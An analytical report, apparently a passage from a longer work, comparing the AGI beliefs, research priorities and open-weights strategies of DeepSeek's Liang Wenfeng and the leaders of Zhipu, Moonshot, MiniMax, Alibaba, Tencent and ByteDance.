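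3. Between two companies that do the job equally well, the one that wants less will win. A company that hopes to take 5% of the world's output will lose to one that is content with 1%, which will lose to one that is content with 0.1%. The process stops only when the share is too small to live on.
4. A company that wants to succeed therefore needs a mechanism that limits its own gains. Liang calls this attitude restraint.
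5. Publishing the weights is a form of restraint, so it makes success more likely.

Almost all of this argument is about how much a company earns. A company could keep its weights secret, charge very little, and still satisfy every step except the last. As it stands, the argument supports low prices but does not require open weights.

DeepSeek may publish its weights to limit its own ability to raise prices, which makes its restraint believable to customers, partners and rivals. It could raise a low price at any time, but published weights are permanent, so if it raised the price too far, any firm with enough chips could offer the same model for less. Liang comes close to this point when he says that open weights are harmless to DeepSeek's business only while its profit margin stays moderate.

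Publishing its models constrains DeepSeek only loosely, however. Liang also says that outside firms cannot run the models as cheaply as DeepSeek can, so it could raise its prices a good deal before they became a threat. And a company that publishes one model can still withhold the next, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max after publishing Qwen3.8-Max.

His older reasons support open weights more directly. In 2024 he said that researchers feel a sense of achievement when others build on their work, and that a strong technical ecosystem mattered more than secrecy. A cheap closed model would provide neither benefit. The new argument mainly gives investors a reason to believe that openness and profit are compatible.

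The claim that the less greedy company wins is also open to doubt, because it assumes that the competing products are equally good. Liang himself gave Waves a counterexample in 2024. He said that Nvidia's chips hold no real secrets, but that a rival would need so long to build a team and catch up that Nvidia's position remains strong. Being early can protect a high price for years. AI customers already pay Anthropic about twice what Moonshot charges for its best model. Liang expects such differences to shrink until AI companies compete mainly on cost, speed of development and user experience. If he is right, his argument will apply once the market matures and the leaders have lost their advantage.

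### The path to AGI

In 2024 Liang told Waves that even his colleagues did not agree on a roadmap. Two years later he described a roadmap to investors as a staircase, in which each step uses the ones below it and raises the level of intelligence until it reaches its own limit.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, was the step for 2025. Liang says it took AI past the best humans at competition mathematics and programming but did not reach AGI.

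**Agents** are the step for 2026. They can do more kinds of work because they use tools and carry out long tasks. Liang expects them to solve everything this method can solve but still be unable to replace an employee.

**Continual learning** is the ability Liang thinks AI is missing. His example is a new employee who has spent two months getting to know a company. If asked to fetch Xiao Wang, the employee knows who that is. An AI has to be told Xiao Wang's job, where he is and how to approach him, because it hasn't spent those two months at the company. Liang says today's AI already does better than people when it has complete instructions and background, but nobody can write down decades of background for every request.

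**AI that improves AI** comes next. A model that can keep learning could do research and develop its own successor, as Liang hopes it will. Leaving robots aside, this is how he defines AGI. ChinaTalk noted that he described this prospect without discussing any dangers.

**Robots** come last in Liang's order, although he thinks they are what most people will need most, because everyday life involves food, housing and travel more than computer work. He reasons that building robots now would take huge amounts of data and labour, but a self-improving AI could do most of that work later.

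One passage in The Low Down's English translation seems to contradict this plan, probably because speech-recognition software confused two Chinese terms. In it, Liang says that building "general intelligence" (通用智能) by hand today would be tiring and poor value, which is strange, since his company exists to build it. Earlier in the Chinese transcript, he makes the same complaint in similar words about "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), meaning robots. The two terms share their last two characters, and the answer fits the rest of the roadmap if he said "embodied".

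Liang told investors that nobody had found a method for continual learning that works well, and that DeepSeek had promising ideas but had not made any of them work. He compares the search to a lucky dip, because anyone could find the answer and no one knows who will. The search needs many people thinking about the problem, but few chips. This makes his belief hard to check from outside, because a company could take continual learning very seriously without spending much on it.

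He has also become less willing to predict when AGI will arrive. In 2024 he said it might take two, five or ten years. When an investor asked him in 2026, he said only that AGI would at least have to be able to learn continually.

### Faster progress without a sudden jump

An investor asked Liang whether a gradual path to AGI meant there would be no critical point. According to The Low Down, he replied that there would be none, but that progress would be "non-linear" because AI can speed up AI research. He calls the stage at which AI develops its own successors the "singularity", but says he uses the word out of habit and that the process will be continuous.

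Both parts of his answer can be true. If AI research speeds up in proportion to how good the AI already is, capability grows like money earning compound interest. It doubles at regular intervals, and each doubling adds more than the last, but no single moment separates slow growth from fast growth.

Stronger feedback would produce a critical point. If the first new version took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the intervals would be 6 months, 5.4, 4.9 and so on. Their total would never exceed 60 months, so an endless series of new versions would fit into five years. In reality, something would break the pattern first. For Liang's position to hold, therefore, something must keep the feedback weak. He doesn't say what in his answer, but it could be the chip shortage he describes elsewhere, since even a very clever researcher needs computing power to run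 experiments.

DeepSeek already tries to use this feedback. Liang says its next model should first help DeepSeek's own staff build the following version faster, and serve customers second. He also ranks a coding agent above specialised agents for finance or medicine. Both choices fit his theory, but a company interested only in revenue might also have prioritised a coding agent, because it is one of the easiest AI products to sell.

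His theory of progress is also in tension with his theory of competition. A company can win by accepting smaller profits only if it can match its rivals' quality. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best model may improve fastest, and its rivals may fall further behind. Liang told investors that DeepSeek trailed the best American labs and hoped to narrow the gap to three or six months. He did not explain how it would do so if the leaders' own AI sped up their research.

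### Is multimodal AI necessary?

Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text. The Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, has reported that DeepSeek treats multimodal AI as a prerequisite for AGI. In the transcript, however, Liang calls it only a component, like web search, and says it is separate from the main line of progress in intelligence.

Liang's earlier statements explain some of the disagreement. In 2024 he named DeepSeek's three bets as mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language, and said that multimodality "might also be a requirement for AGI." A reader of that interview could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek considered multimodality essential, though Liang said only that it might be.

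Liang tells investors that DeepSeek will have to do multimodal work eventually, is already doing it, and plans to build it into later versions of V4. But he doesn't think the lack of multimodal ability holds back progress now, because researchers can still find out whether their training methods work, even if the model cannot do certain tasks. Since 2024 he has changed his mind about the timing, but perhaps not about whether AGI will eventually need sight and sound.

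The low priority also fits what he told Yu in 2023, that the essence of human intelligence might be language, and that people who believe they are thinking may be weaving language in their heads. Someone who believes that would naturally work on text first.

### What DeepSeek declines to build

Liang judges a project by whether it is a step toward greater intelligence, and he thinks video generation is not. After OpenAI introduced its video model Sora, he says, companies of every size rushed to copy it, and the small ones later gave up. He accepts that video generation is a good business but sees no connection between it and AGI. For the same reason, he rejects 3D generation and, for now, world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change.

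He applies the same standard to DeepSeek's own customers. He compares consumer apps to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon further along the road, and says DeepSeek will pick up the seeds it passes but will not stop for them. DeepSeek once considered no longer maintaining its public chatbot, but the users stayed. He told investors that the API needs only a few people to run it and has no sales or customer service staff. He admits that many of DeepSeek's products are unfinished and that the company has not tried to finish them. Users complain about false answers from its models, but he considers these a product problem that can wait.

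Liang said in 2024 that he would like other companies to build the applications, and the investors in the second round fit that plan. They include the delivery company Meituan, the games company NetEase, the phone maker vivo, the appliance maker Midea and the car maker Geely, all of which could put DeepSeek's models into their own products. Liang told the May meeting that he had chosen investors whose interests were close to DeepSeek's and who had little hostility towards it. Tencent is an odd choice by that standard, since it builds competing models.

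A small company would have had to refuse most of these projects anyway, but DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in its two funding rounds in 2026, so a lack of money will no longer be a good explanation. If it still has no video generator and no advertising business in a year or two, the case that it avoids them out of conviction will be much stronger.

### How the staff spend their time

Liang described much the same way of managing people in 2023 and 2026. High-Flyer set no performance targets even for its sales staff, and he told Yu that innovation needs as little management as possible. At DeepSeek, managers assign "proper work", which is whatever the whole company has to do together, such as releasing V4. Liang wants it to take up no more than half of anyone's time. In the other half, researchers choose their own subjects and may use the company's chips if there are enough.

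He says people rarely work overtime, partly because research needs a relaxed mind and partly because a company that turns down most projects has less to do. ChinaTalk contrasts this with "996", the custom in Chinese technology companies of working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

One well-documented result supports the method. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, began as a young researcher's own idea. He thought of it after studying how the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, had developed. DeepSeek formed a team, which spent months making it work. According to Waves, the new design needed 5% to 13% of the memory that the usual one did. It helped DeepSeek cut its prices so far that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs too. A manager with a fixed plan might well have rejected the idea,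 since changes to the attention mechanism had rarely succeeded. But one success does not show how much of the free time produces nothing, and Liang himself told Yu that innovation is expensive and sometimes wasteful.

Most of the other evidence about daily life at DeepSeek comes from Liang, and some of his statements are hard to reconcile. He says that he decides by consensus and has little power to push through anything the staff do not want. Yet he controls the company's votes, and in May he was already making some departments more hierarchical. He also told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, the slow work of preparing examples for a model to learn from, because progress at this stage depends on it. This work could fit within the half of their time that the company assigns. If it takes longer, the researchers Liang relies on most for new ideas have the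 least time to look for them.

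## What do the leaders of the other labs believe?

Liang Wenfeng can put off products because he controls DeepSeek and paid for much of its research himself. The leaders of the other six labs have to satisfy public shareholders, outside investors or a parent company. Most of them also say they want to build AGI, but they disagree about what today's models lack and how to pay for the work in the meantime. Leaders from four of the labs set out their views on the same day at the AGI-Next summit. For the leaders of MiniMax and ByteDance and the head of the Alibaba group, the best evidence comes from speeches, an earnings call and press reports of staff meetings.

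### Tang Jie: machines that think like people

Tang Jie helped found Zhipu in 2019 to find out whether machines could think even a little like people. His laboratory at Tsinghua was then doing well in knowledge graphs and graph neural networks, two methods for working with linked facts. According to ChinaTalk, he told the summit that the lab suspended both and moved everyone to large models. This was three years before ChatGPT made such models popular.

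Tang takes his research plan from the way people learn. A child first memorises a great deal and later learns to reason, and language models have developed in the same order. To find the next step, he asks what people can do that models cannot. People merge sight, sound and touch into one impression, keep learning, and have short-term, working and long-term memory. Tang adds a fourth level of memory, humanity's written record in places like Wikipedia, and thinks models will need an equivalent of all four.

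The last ability on Tang's list is self-awareness, which would let a model explain why it produced something and what its goals were. He said experts disagree about whether this is possible, and that he leans towards thinking it is. His team has defined five layers of thinking, and he allows that AI might one day reach consciousness at the highest level.

Zhipu draws research topics from the comparison with people, but the comparison is a poor guide to the order in which machines will master them. Lin Junyang told the same audience that vision models could pick out very fine details but failed to tell left from right. Lin, who is short-sighted, finds it much easier to tell left from right than to see fine details.

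Zhipu's main commercial decision, to bet on coding, came from its disappointment with a chatbot. Tang told the panel, in Geopolitechs' translation, that the company had hurried to launch the chatbot in 2023. By the time it came out, around August or September, a dozen rivals were already on the market and none had attracted as many users as expected. He concluded that chat alone did not solve people's real problems. Zhipu turned to coding in early 2025, after intense internal debate.

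GLM-4.5, the coding model it released that July, failed to produce a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies when users asked for one in a single request. The team then collected many programming environments in which the model could run its code, check whether it worked and learn from the result. Tang connects coding to his theory of the mind, though the theory doesn't single it out. He said that once a model can finish long tasks on a computer, it will be able to do a whole job, and that only then can AI move into the physical world.

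Tang was sure that a new "paradigm" would emerge in 2026, though perhaps not at Zhipu. A paradigm here is a basic way of making models more capable, such as reinforcement learning or pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Continual learning was among his candidates. In May, Liang Wenfeng told investors that nobody had yet found a method for it that worked well.

### Yang Zhilin: efficiency, long context and taste

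Yang Zhilin gave the summit's most technical talk. He argued that Moonshot could build better agents by improving token efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each token of its training text, and context length, which is how much text the model can take into account at once.

Token efficiency matters because good training text is limited. If a model learns as much from one token as it used to from two, its developer has in effect doubled the supply. Yang said Moonshot had achieved this with Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). Training was unstable at first, so the team added a correction called QK-Clip and used it to complete Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

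An agent needs long context to keep track of what it has already done. Yang said K2 could make two or three hundred tool calls during a task, and each call adds text that the model may need later. He also used context to explain why transformers, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer has little advantage on short passages but predicts text much better on long ones.

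The standard attention mechanism becomes slow on long texts because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. Moonshot's next design, Kimi Linear, uses a method that needs less computation. Yang reported that it ran six to ten times faster and beat standard attention on long tasks. His plan is the easiest of the leaders' plans for other researchers to test, because he named the methods and said how large the gains were.

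Yang's third theme was "taste". He said that one model's tokens are not interchangeable with another's, unlike electricity, which is the same whichever power station produces it. He therefore expects models to differ in character and judgement as well as ability. This would let a small company survive beside much larger ones, so it is a convenient belief for Moonshot's founder. Moonshot's prices offer some support for it, since customers pay more than three times as much per output token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as for MiniMax's M4. But K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model when it came out, so they may be paying for ability rather than taste.

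Yang explained why Moonshot should continue pursuing AGI with the answer from Kimi that he read to the audience. It described AGI as the route to civilisation's upper bound and said that fear must not halt progress. It doesn't indicate when he expects to succeed.

### Yan Junjie: every kind of data, for everyone

Yan Junjie believes that AGI will arrive and that no single company will own it. He argued this in his keynote "Everyone's AI" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (full text in MiniMax, 2025). He expects many models to succeed for three reasons. Companies train their models towards different goals, such as reliability or imagination. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models. Open-source models are also catching up quickly, although the best performance may still come from closed ones.

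All three reasons depend on no company getting too far ahead. But Yan told the audience that AI supported or produced more than 70% of MiniMax's code and 90% of its data analysis, and that better models help build still better ones. A company with a stronger model and more chips could use the same process to pull away, which would also undermine Liang's theory of restraint.

Yan also expected AI to remain affordable. He said model sizes had hardly grown in a year and a half because slow models drive users away, and he did not expect the cost of training a single model to rise much. His point about speed has held up better than his point about size. MiniMax's M4 is now more than twice the size of Kimi K2, but it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

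Yan's most distinctive belief is that AGI needs every kind of data. When MiniMax reported its 2025 results in March 2026, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether it would be faster to master one kind of data first. According to a machine-made transcript in Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2026), Yan replied that people had been asking him this since the company's first day. He called the combination of language, images, sound and video a prerequisite for greater intelligence. MiniMax had spent four years building a separate model for each, and would now begin to merge them.

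Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, sees no connection between video generation and AGI. Both men have acted on their views since their companies were young, so neither seems to have invented his argument for investors. But Yan's belief also suits his business. He told the analysts that video generation was one of the largest markets in AI after coding and assistants, and MiniMax earned two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from its own AI products.

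Yan no longer describes MiniMax as only a model company and wants to turn it into an AI platform, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax’s ARR tops USD 150 million* (2026). He describes a platform's value as the "density" of the intelligence it supplies multiplied by the number of tokens it processes. The formula has no units and can't be calculated, but it shows why he wants both high quality and heavy use.

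He is willing to lose money on the way. MiniMax's adjusted loss for 2025 was $250 million, more than three times its revenue of $79 million. In May he told a government press briefing that the industry's main problem was still how to develop faster, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

### Alibaba: Eddie Wu's superintelligence and Lin Junyang's students

Eddie Wu, who runs the Alibaba group, has made the boldest forecast of any of these leaders. On 24 September 2025 he told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning, followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI) that surpasses people and improves itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

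Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the full text. Wu describes three stages:

1. AI learns from people by absorbing the text they have written.
2. AI assists people by using tools and acting in the world. Wu placed the present here, and said that better coding was necessary for progress towards AGI.
3. AI improves itself and surpasses people. For this it must learn continually and have direct access to raw data about the physical world.

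Wu illustrated the need for raw data with the example of a car company planning next year's model. Its managers rely on customer surveys and discussion, which are second-hand summaries of how people use their cars. Wu said an AI with all the data from the vehicles could design a better car than any committee. His example explains how AI might notice things that people miss, but it doesn't show that these discoveries would amount to intelligence beyond the human level in every field.

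In the second half of the speech, Wu predicted that large models would become the operating system of the future and huge AI clouds would become its computers. He said that only five or six such clouds might eventually exist worldwide, and that Alibaba intended to own one. The company planned to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years, and expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

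The spending is strong evidence that Wu expects demand for AI to grow enormously, but weaker evidence that he expects superintelligence, because growth in demand alone could justify it. Wu said token use was doubling every two or three months, which would multiply it by at least sixteen in a year.

Wu also called tokens the electricity of the future, less than four months before Yang told AGI-Next that intelligence was nothing like electricity. Each view suits the speaker's business. A cloud company can sell tokens from anyone's model and wants as many customers as possible, while a model company needs customers to care whose tokens they buy. Still, the few large clouds Wu describes could coexist with the many successful models Yan describes. MiniMax, for example, has a cloud services agreement with Alibaba, according to its shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps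 for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026).

Wu chose what he called the path of openness for Qwen and said it should become the Android of the AI era. Google gives away Android's core software and earns money from the services around it, and Alibaba could do the same with models and cloud computing. But Alibaba was less open in practice than Wu's promise suggested. On the day of the speech, it released Qwen3-Max through an API and a chat site without publishing the weights, although Geopolitechs mistakenly described the model as Alibaba's most powerful open-source model. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max in 2026 was therefore a return to its usual policy.

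Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen's technical work, described his motives in much humbler terms. Qwen's smallest early model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was an internal tool for cheap experiments. When a junior colleague wanted to publish it, Lin objected that it was almost useless. The colleague replied that many master's and doctoral students could not afford to experiment on anything larger, and that a small model might let them graduate on time. Phone makers later asked for a model with between 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Qwen made one.

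Qwen's range of languages grew in a similar way. Lin had assumed Chinese and English were enough until the Korean developers of another model told him Qwen didn't work in Korean. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. By January 2026, Qwen3 covered 119 languages and dialects, but not yet African languages, for which data is hard to collect. Lin said that anyone who didn't want to help all of humanity might do better not to build AI at all.

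Lin and Wu also described progress very differently. Wu spoke of a "singularity" after which technology would accelerate beyond imagination. Lin, the engineer who was supposed to build Wu's superintelligence, said that the technology was advancing in a straight line and only seemed exponential to its users because a small improvement in coding can create a great deal of value. He said the work looked crude from the inside and full of embarrassing bugs. Both could be right, since Wu was talking about a future stage and Lin about the present.

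### Yao Shunyu: better models matter less to consumers

At AGI-Next, his first public appearance for Tencent, Yao Shunyu said that most people use a chatbot as an improved search engine and can't tell when it gets better at abstract mathematics, but businesses can. He imagined an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. The best model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one gets five or six. The weaker model is even less useful than its score implies, because the employee doesn't know which answers are wrong and has to check them all. Yao therefore expected the gap between the best models and the rest to matter more and more in business.

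If he is right, Chinese labs can't rely on selling second-best models cheaply. But their long lead on OpenRouter suggests that many developers still accept a weaker model at a lower price, at least for work that is easy to check.

Yao believes Tencent should give its models more *context*, or information about the user and the situation. If someone asks what to eat today, a smarter model helps less than one that knows the weather, the neighbourhood and what the person's spouse likes. Tencent owns WeChat, China's main messaging app, so its users could choose to forward their chats to its assistant. For business tools, Yao wanted to start with Tencent's own staff. A start-up has to pay people to produce examples of programming work, but a company with 100,000 employees can learn from the work they already do.

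Like Tang and Liang Wenfeng, Yao is interested in autonomous learning. He said that when he promoted his work in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, he opened his presentation by calling autonomous learning the most important feature of superintelligence. By January he thought it had already begun on a small scale, because Anthropic's Claude was writing 95% of the code for its own project and the coding company Cursor was retraining on fresh user data every few hours. He expected gradual change and thought the greatest difficulty was imagination, because nobody had decided what a self-learning system would have to do to convince people that it worked.

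### ByteDance: the app first, then the model

ByteDance's leaders rarely explain their thinking in public, and the press learns of it mainly from staff meetings held by the chief executive, Liang Rubo. At one in February 2025, the company set three aims for the year: to explore the upper limits of intelligence, find new ways for people to interact with AI, and strengthen network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join it. Only the first aim is about research. Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* put the AI staff at nearly 2,500.

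A year later, Liang Rubo told staff that ByteDance's main focus was the Doubao assistant and its foreign counterpart, Dola (Sun, 2026, *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*). Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) calls the company's method "product-first", meaning that it designs a product before the technology is ready and trusts that its models will soon catch up.

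On August 6, Liang Rubo told a companywide meeting that ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). He said the company would keep developing its own models and accept a weaker position for a while to build a stronger technical foundation. He also said that the Doubao app was still competitive. Yao's argument would predict this, since consumers notice the quality of an app sooner than that of the model inside it.

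ByteDance's leaders have said little about why their main Doubao models stay closed. The best explanation comes from *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, published by Hugging Face, the site where most labs release their weights. ByteDance opens selected work, such as a coding model and another that operates software on a screen, while competing through products with very large audiences. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. A company with that many users gains less than a start-up from the attention that free weights attract. This explanation fits ByteDance's behaviour, but it is an outsider's inference, and its leaders might give a different reason.

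### Four points of comparison

The table sets the leaders side by side. A dash means that the statements discussed here do not settle the point.

| Leader | AGI and its timing | Research or products first | Home or foreign market | Attitude to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | New paradigm in 2026; no date for AGI | Research, with coding as the main commercial bet | Mostly state customers at home | The gap may be widening |
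| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Worth pursuing despite fear; no date | Research on model design | — | — |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Will arrive; no date | Both together | Mostly foreign | No company will monopolise AI |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | "Inevitable", later described as present | Cloud infrastructure and models together | Home, with growing foreign business | — |
| Lin Junyang, formerly Alibaba | Steady progress; no date | The model is the product | Users in every country | 20% chance that a Chinese company will lead |
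| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Gradual and already under way | Products that make good use of context | Home first | High chance that a Chinese company will lead |
| Liang Rubo, ByteDance | — | Products, with more patience for research since August | Both | Accepts a temporary lag |

#### Belief in AGI

None of these statements gives a year in which AGI will arrive. Wu came closest in November 2025, when he told a conference in Wuzhen that AGI was already a reality, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). Six weeks earlier he had called it inevitable, which implies that it was still to come. The technology had hardly changed in between, but the name of his second stage had changed from "autonomous action" to "AGI". Unless the reporter simplified his words, Wu uses the term loosely, so we can learn very little from his belief that AGI is certain.

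The others make more modest predictions about particular abilities. Lin thought it would be at least another year before a model's memory felt like an old friend's. Yan expected coding systems to go from being tools to something like colleagues during 2026. These forecasts are more useful than a date for AGI because outsiders can check them while the leader who made them is still in the job.

#### Research or products

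Lin, Yan and Yang see little conflict between research and products. Lin said that a model that can carry out tasks by itself *is* the product, so improving the model improves the product. Yan says that a model's abilities define what his products can do. Yao disagrees in part. He said that, in his experience with business customers, a company could get ten or even a hundred times more value from an existing model just by deploying it better. That leaves plenty of useful work for a large company like Tencent, whose models are not the best.

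Research and products compete for chips, and Lin said that serving existing customers used up most of Qwen's. So although he believed that the model is the product, he still had to choose between using chips for research and using them for products.

#### Customers at home and abroad

Yao, Lin and Yan all see more demand for paid AI abroad. Yao said that Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for software, so companies that make coding agents had to look for customers overseas. Lin had just returned from San Francisco, where American firms were using far more tokens for coding than anyone in China. Yan's company, MiniMax, earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Alibaba announced its first cloud regions in Brazil, France and the Netherlands on the day of Wu's speech.

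Zhipu is the main exception among the start-ups. ChinaTalk describes it as focused on state customers, and of the speakers, Tang asked most directly for government help. He wanted the government to improve the business environment so that researchers like Lin could spend less time on deliveries to customers.

MiniMax depends on foreign customers, which gives Yan a commercial reason to say that AI belongs to everyone. He would find it difficult to sell to Americans while describing AI as a contest between their country and his. He may also be sincere, since he presented the company's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", as its founding vision, and MiniMax built products for foreign users early.

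#### Can China take the lead?

The AGI-Next moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the chance was quite high. Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. Tang didn't give a number.

Yao and Lin agreed on most of the facts, including that China was short of computing power and that its investors and researchers preferred safe projects. They differed over how companies come to lead. Yao pointed to manufacturing and electric cars, where Chinese firms copied a proven idea and then did it better. Lin gave more weight to America's head start and to the computing power its labs can use for research on the next generation of models.

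Whether Yao is right depends on how often the basic methods change. A fast and efficient follower can overtake the inventor if the methods stay the same for years, but not if a new one puts the inventor ahead again every year or two. Yao thought OpenAI was the company most likely to find the next new method by 2027. He also said that China's biggest shortage might be of people willing to bet on new paradigms. Chinese teams are confident that they can reproduce pretraining within months, he said, because others have shown that it works, but few will take on long-term memory or continual learning. His optimism is therefore justified only if the field moves slowly or Chinese research culture changes.

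Tang thought the change had begun, and named Lin, Yao and Moonshot's founders as young people who take real risks. At least two labs, Tang's and Liang Wenfeng's, are trying to solve the kind of problem that Yao says Chinese researchers avoid, though neither has succeeded yet.

In his warning about the gap with America, Tang said that Chinese labs were winning among open models and enjoying it, while most American models were closed. Anyone who pays can test the closed models that American labs sell, but his point holds for rankings that include only open models, which leave out America's best work, and for the methods and models that American labs keep to themselves.

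Later evidence supports him. In August Liang Rubo gave his staff a similar assessment of ByteDance's language models, and the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index has grown since late October. The index is the more reliable evidence, because a chief executive may exaggerate a gap to make people work harder.

The panel treated the United States as a standard to reach and a source of good ideas. Lin admired how closely Anthropic worked with its business customers. Yao praised Claude for being pleasant to use even when it didn't top the rankings, and said that Chinese labs cared too much about scores. He made an exception for DeepSeek, which he thought focused on what was right to build. He suggested that the most useful thing China could do was teach people to use products like Claude and ChatGPT, but added that Claude might not be available there and recommended Kimi and Zhipu.

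### Founders and managers

Yan can hold to his unpopular bet on video and sound, even if analysts question it, because he controls MiniMax. He is its founder, chairman, chief executive, chief technology officer and one of its controlling shareholders. According to the company's circular, some of its shares carry ten votes each on most matters, while ordinary investors' shares carry one, which makes his strategy hard to vote down.

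Founders can also spend their own wealth on their beliefs. When MiniMax raised $2 billion, it announced that Yan would give 1% of the company's total equity, from his own holdings, to the open-source AI community over four years. The pledge was also good advertising, since MiniMax published it on Hugging Face, whose users would benefit from it, but it would cost Yan far more than a speech.

Tang, who shares the leadership of Zhipu with its chief executive, has less formal power than Yan. He says that "we" argued about the coding decision and then chose, so it is unclear how much of the decision was his.

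A manager inside a large group has to fit personal beliefs into the group's plans. Yao came from OpenAI with an interest in self-learning systems, but when the moderator asked about his new job, he talked about Tencent's strength in consumer products and the data its employees produce. He may believe all of it, but someone in his post at ByteDance or Alibaba would probably have stressed different things. It is not obvious that what Yan or Yang stresses depends on his company in the same way.

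Lin's career shows that a manager's public standing may count for little. According to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026), he joined Alibaba's research academy in 2019 after his master's degree, took charge of Qwen in 2022 and in 2025, at 32, became the youngest employee to reach the senior rank of P10. He still reported to Zhou Jingren, the cloud business's technology chief. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still use the transformer in three years, the time a new chip takes to develop. He answered that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. The transformer remained in use, and he told AGI-Next that he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

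Lin resigned on 3 March 2026, less than two months after the summit. Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of Qwen's training, left the same day, and Alibaba gave no official explanation at first, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026). In Yicai's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, an unnamed insider blamed Lin's departure on Alibaba's habit of setting several teams to work on the same important project, and said Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a well-known AI scholar who had joined the company a year earlier. This is one anonymous account, and Lin may have had other reasons to leave.

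Zhou outranked Lin, but his views did not settle Alibaba's policy either. In an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated in Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, he said that keeping models closed was riskier than opening them, because open models would at least catch up. Alibaba still withheld Qwen4-Max.

Wu and Liang Rubo have much more power than Lin or Zhou had, because they run entire corporate groups. Wu's 380 billion yuan is more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds, but most of it pays for data centres that Alibaba can rent to customers whether or not Qwen reaches superintelligence. Yan and Liang Wenfeng have made bets that are harder to reverse, since their companies have no cloud or shopping business to fall back on if they are wrong about AI.

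## Why do most Chinese labs publish their weights?

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, Yang Zhilin told an interviewer that a lab with a leading model would probably be irrational to publish it. Closed labs attract more talent and money, he said, and publishing was something laggards did to stir things up. In July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2. A month later Yang called the decision a mixture of belief and market tactics. Publishing did not improve the model, but it helped Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that wanted to build a legal agent on K2. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) quote both interviews in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila.

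It is hard to tell from a single decision whether a lab published its weights out of belief or as a tactic. But the explanations for open weights lead to different expectations about which labs will publish, and on what terms.

| Explanation | How publishing helps the lab | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | It need not help | The lab publishes its best models on generous terms, even at a cost |
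| Recruiting | Researchers get public credit for their work | Labs publish papers and weights, but may restrict commercial use |
| Catching up | A lab with few customers gets attention | Labs charge or close once their models are good enough to sell |
| Foreign distrust | Customers can run the model on servers they trust | Labs that sell to foreign businesses publish |
| Cloud sales | Free models attract developers who then rent computing power | Labs with cloud businesses publish most, and hinder rival clouds |
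| Scarce chips | Other companies' servers carry some of the users | Labs with few chips publish, and labs with many do not |

Liang Wenfeng has long said that openness attracts researchers. Tiezhen Wang, formerly Hugging Face's head for the Asia-Pacific region, says this may be because open work carries its makers' names, so they can take their reputation to the next job (Grace and Graylin, *Virtual Fireside*). But researchers get the same credit whether or not the licence lets other companies sell the model. Recruiting can therefore explain why a lab publishes its weights, but not why DeepSeek lets anyone sell its models while Moonshot does not.

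Kotasthane and colleagues add that Chinese models are cheap to train and that free models hurt American labs by pushing prices down. Neither point explains much about why an individual lab would publish. The lab has already spent the training money either way, and publishing means giving up future sales. If American prices fall, every Chinese lab benefits, including those that kept their models closed.

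One argument against the idea that labs publish their weights because chips are scarce is that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity, and that Alibaba, which has the most computing power, publishes the most models. But spare capacity elsewhere in China is little use to a lab that cannot get it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run short of computing power. Moonshot still published the weights, which let other companies serve customers it could not.

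### How an open lab earns money

Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. Anyone can download them, but running them takes a cluster of expensive chips and engineers to keep it busy, secure and up to date. Most businesses would rather pay someone else to do this. Grace and Graylin therefore say that customers of an open model's API pay for the service of running it, not for permission to use it. But customers can switch to another host, which limits how much the lab can charge.

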